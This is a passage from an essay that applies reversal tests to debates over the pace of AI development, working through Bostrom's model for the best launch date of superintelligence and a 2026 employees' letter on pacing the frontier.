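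Alexander adds that the world would be dangerous without AI too. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thinks that without AI there is a more than 50 per cent chance that people will be dead or on the way to social collapse within a century. He rightly does not use this comparison between having AI and never having it as an argument against short pauses. If a 50 per cent risk were spread evenly over the century, and successful AI would end it, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below about 19.4 per cent. An even smaller cut would be enough if he is right that the other problems will take a few generations to become critical.

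### Bostrom's best date for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom, who published the reversal test with Ord in 2006, compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but may die while waiting.

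In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is today, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy is 1,400 × (1 − x), which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

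This shows only that launching now can be better than never launching. To find out whether next year would be better still, Bostrom lets the launch happen at any time t. Each person's yearly hazard of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The probability that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and declines as safety work progresses:

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt).

A person's expected remaining years are then

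E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by 1,400 years. The best date is where the slope of E is zero:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

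Suppose safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50 per cent, eight months if it is 20 per cent, and zero if it is 5 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, an extra year removes 5 points of risk, while each person has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year removes only 1 point, but people are just as likely to die during it, so the best choice can be to wait, but not indefinitely.

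The best wait is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, people should wait 3.9 years if safety work halves the risk every year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If safety work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, they should launch at once, because waiting would gain them too little.

The next table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year. The last column, an addition to Bostrom's model, gives humanity's chance of survival if other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year until a successful launch ends them.

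| Launch after (years) | Risk that the launch kills everyone (per cent) | Life expectancy of people now alive (years) | Humanity's chance of survival (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 700 | 50 |
| 5 | 30 | 875 | 70 |
| 9.4 | 19 | 910 | 81 |
| 20 | 6 | 813 | 92 |
| 38 | 0.9 | 561 | 95 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 152 | 90 |
| Never | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If the world plans to launch in year 5, launching somewhat later would increase life expectancy and launching earlier would reduce it. If it plans to launch in year 20, the opposite is true. So the claim that delay is better for people now alive, and speeding up worse, holds only when the planned launch is before the best date, 9.4 years. Even then, moving the launch from year 5 to year 15 leaves life expectancy unchanged, and any longer delay reduces it. Someone who defended launching at 9.4 years would have a full answer to the reversal test, because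 they could use the formula to explain why a change in either direction is worse.

The best launch date for life expectancy differs from the safest one for humanity. Between about 10 and 38 years, each further year of delay shortens the expected lives of people now alive but makes humanity more likely to survive. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether a launch planned for year 20 should happen earlier or later. In the opening note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had also planned to study how to minimise existential risk but left that for future work. His dates therefore don't show that delay raises existential risk.

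One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same analysis would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. This resembles a swap test, because it keeps the rule but changes the generation that applies it. The objection overstates the case for really tiny chances, since the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least about 3 per cent. But with a 5 per cent chance and no prospect of improving it, the basic model does recommend launching immediately. A generation that followed this advice in 1900 would probably have prevented everyone now alive from being born. Bostrom replied to criticism of this kind that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and that he doesn't consider them the only thing that matters.

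Bostrom's later models separate the time until AGI exists from any pause before people deploy it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 20 per cent, and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The rate then rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months and falls to 25 per cent a year for the following year, before dropping further. The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months. If people could also shorten the five years, the best policy would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

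So he favours faster development and slower deployment, which is consistent because they are different variables. But in this scenario, the faster course raises the risk at launch from about 8 to about 10 per cent. It is better for people now alive only because the launch comes four years sooner.

The policy also assumes that a world that hurries to AGI will still be able to pause there. A developer could pause alone for as long as it stayed ahead of its rivals, but Bostrom notes that the leading companies are now only a few months apart. If racing to AGI made a pause of 1.3 years impossible, the faster course would lose much of its advantage. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, which he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. His criticism is fair for the scenarios that favour acceleration, but not for the one in which the risk is 50 per cent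 and people should wait more than nine years.

### The 2026 letter on pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

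Some news reports, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented this as a request to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the signers asked only for ways to coordinate a slowdown later. The variable is therefore the world's ability to slow AI development, not the speed of development. The reverse question is whether the world would be safer with less of this ability, and the signers can easily answer no.

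Their opponents can also answer the test easily. Someone might think that governments would misuse the power to slow AI down, and that the less of it they have the better. The signers say the world now lacks the tools to slow AI down, and it would be no surprise if the lowest possible level of this power were the safest, as could also be true of the number of extremely intelligent people. Fist and Khan offer a better reply than an appeal to status quo bias. They argue that if AI suddenly became much more dangerous, politicians would act whether or not they had prepared, and would probably do it badly. They mention a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also stop people from using new computing power for other purposes.

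Fist and Khan also complain that "pacing" is vague. In their version, governments would identify the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies to move people and computers from these to safety work or to applications such as medicine. The variable is the share of resources that goes into the dangerous research. Fist and Khan can readily accept the reverse claim, that moving resources from safety work and medicine into that research would raise the risk. They can do so without saying AI progress as a whole is too fast, because they think this kind of pacing need not slow innovation overall.

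If automation speeds up research, keeping the speed "as now" could mean keeping today's speed or letting today's acceleration continue. The double reversal test can separate these views. Suppose automation is about to double the speed of AI development, and governments could keep it at today's speed by introducing limits that halve it. Some years later, new ideas become harder to find and the boost from automation disappears. If the limits remain, development will slow to half of today's speed.

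Someone who would introduce the limits and later lift them is defending today's speed, and should explain why it is better than half or double that speed. One answer might be that safety agencies have built their methods around today's speed. Someone who would introduce the limits and keep them apparently thinks that half of today's speed is safer, and should already favour a slowdown now, unless their only objection is the trouble of setting up the limits. Someone who would never introduce them accepts a doubling of speed from automation, and can be asked whether they would also welcome one from government subsidies.
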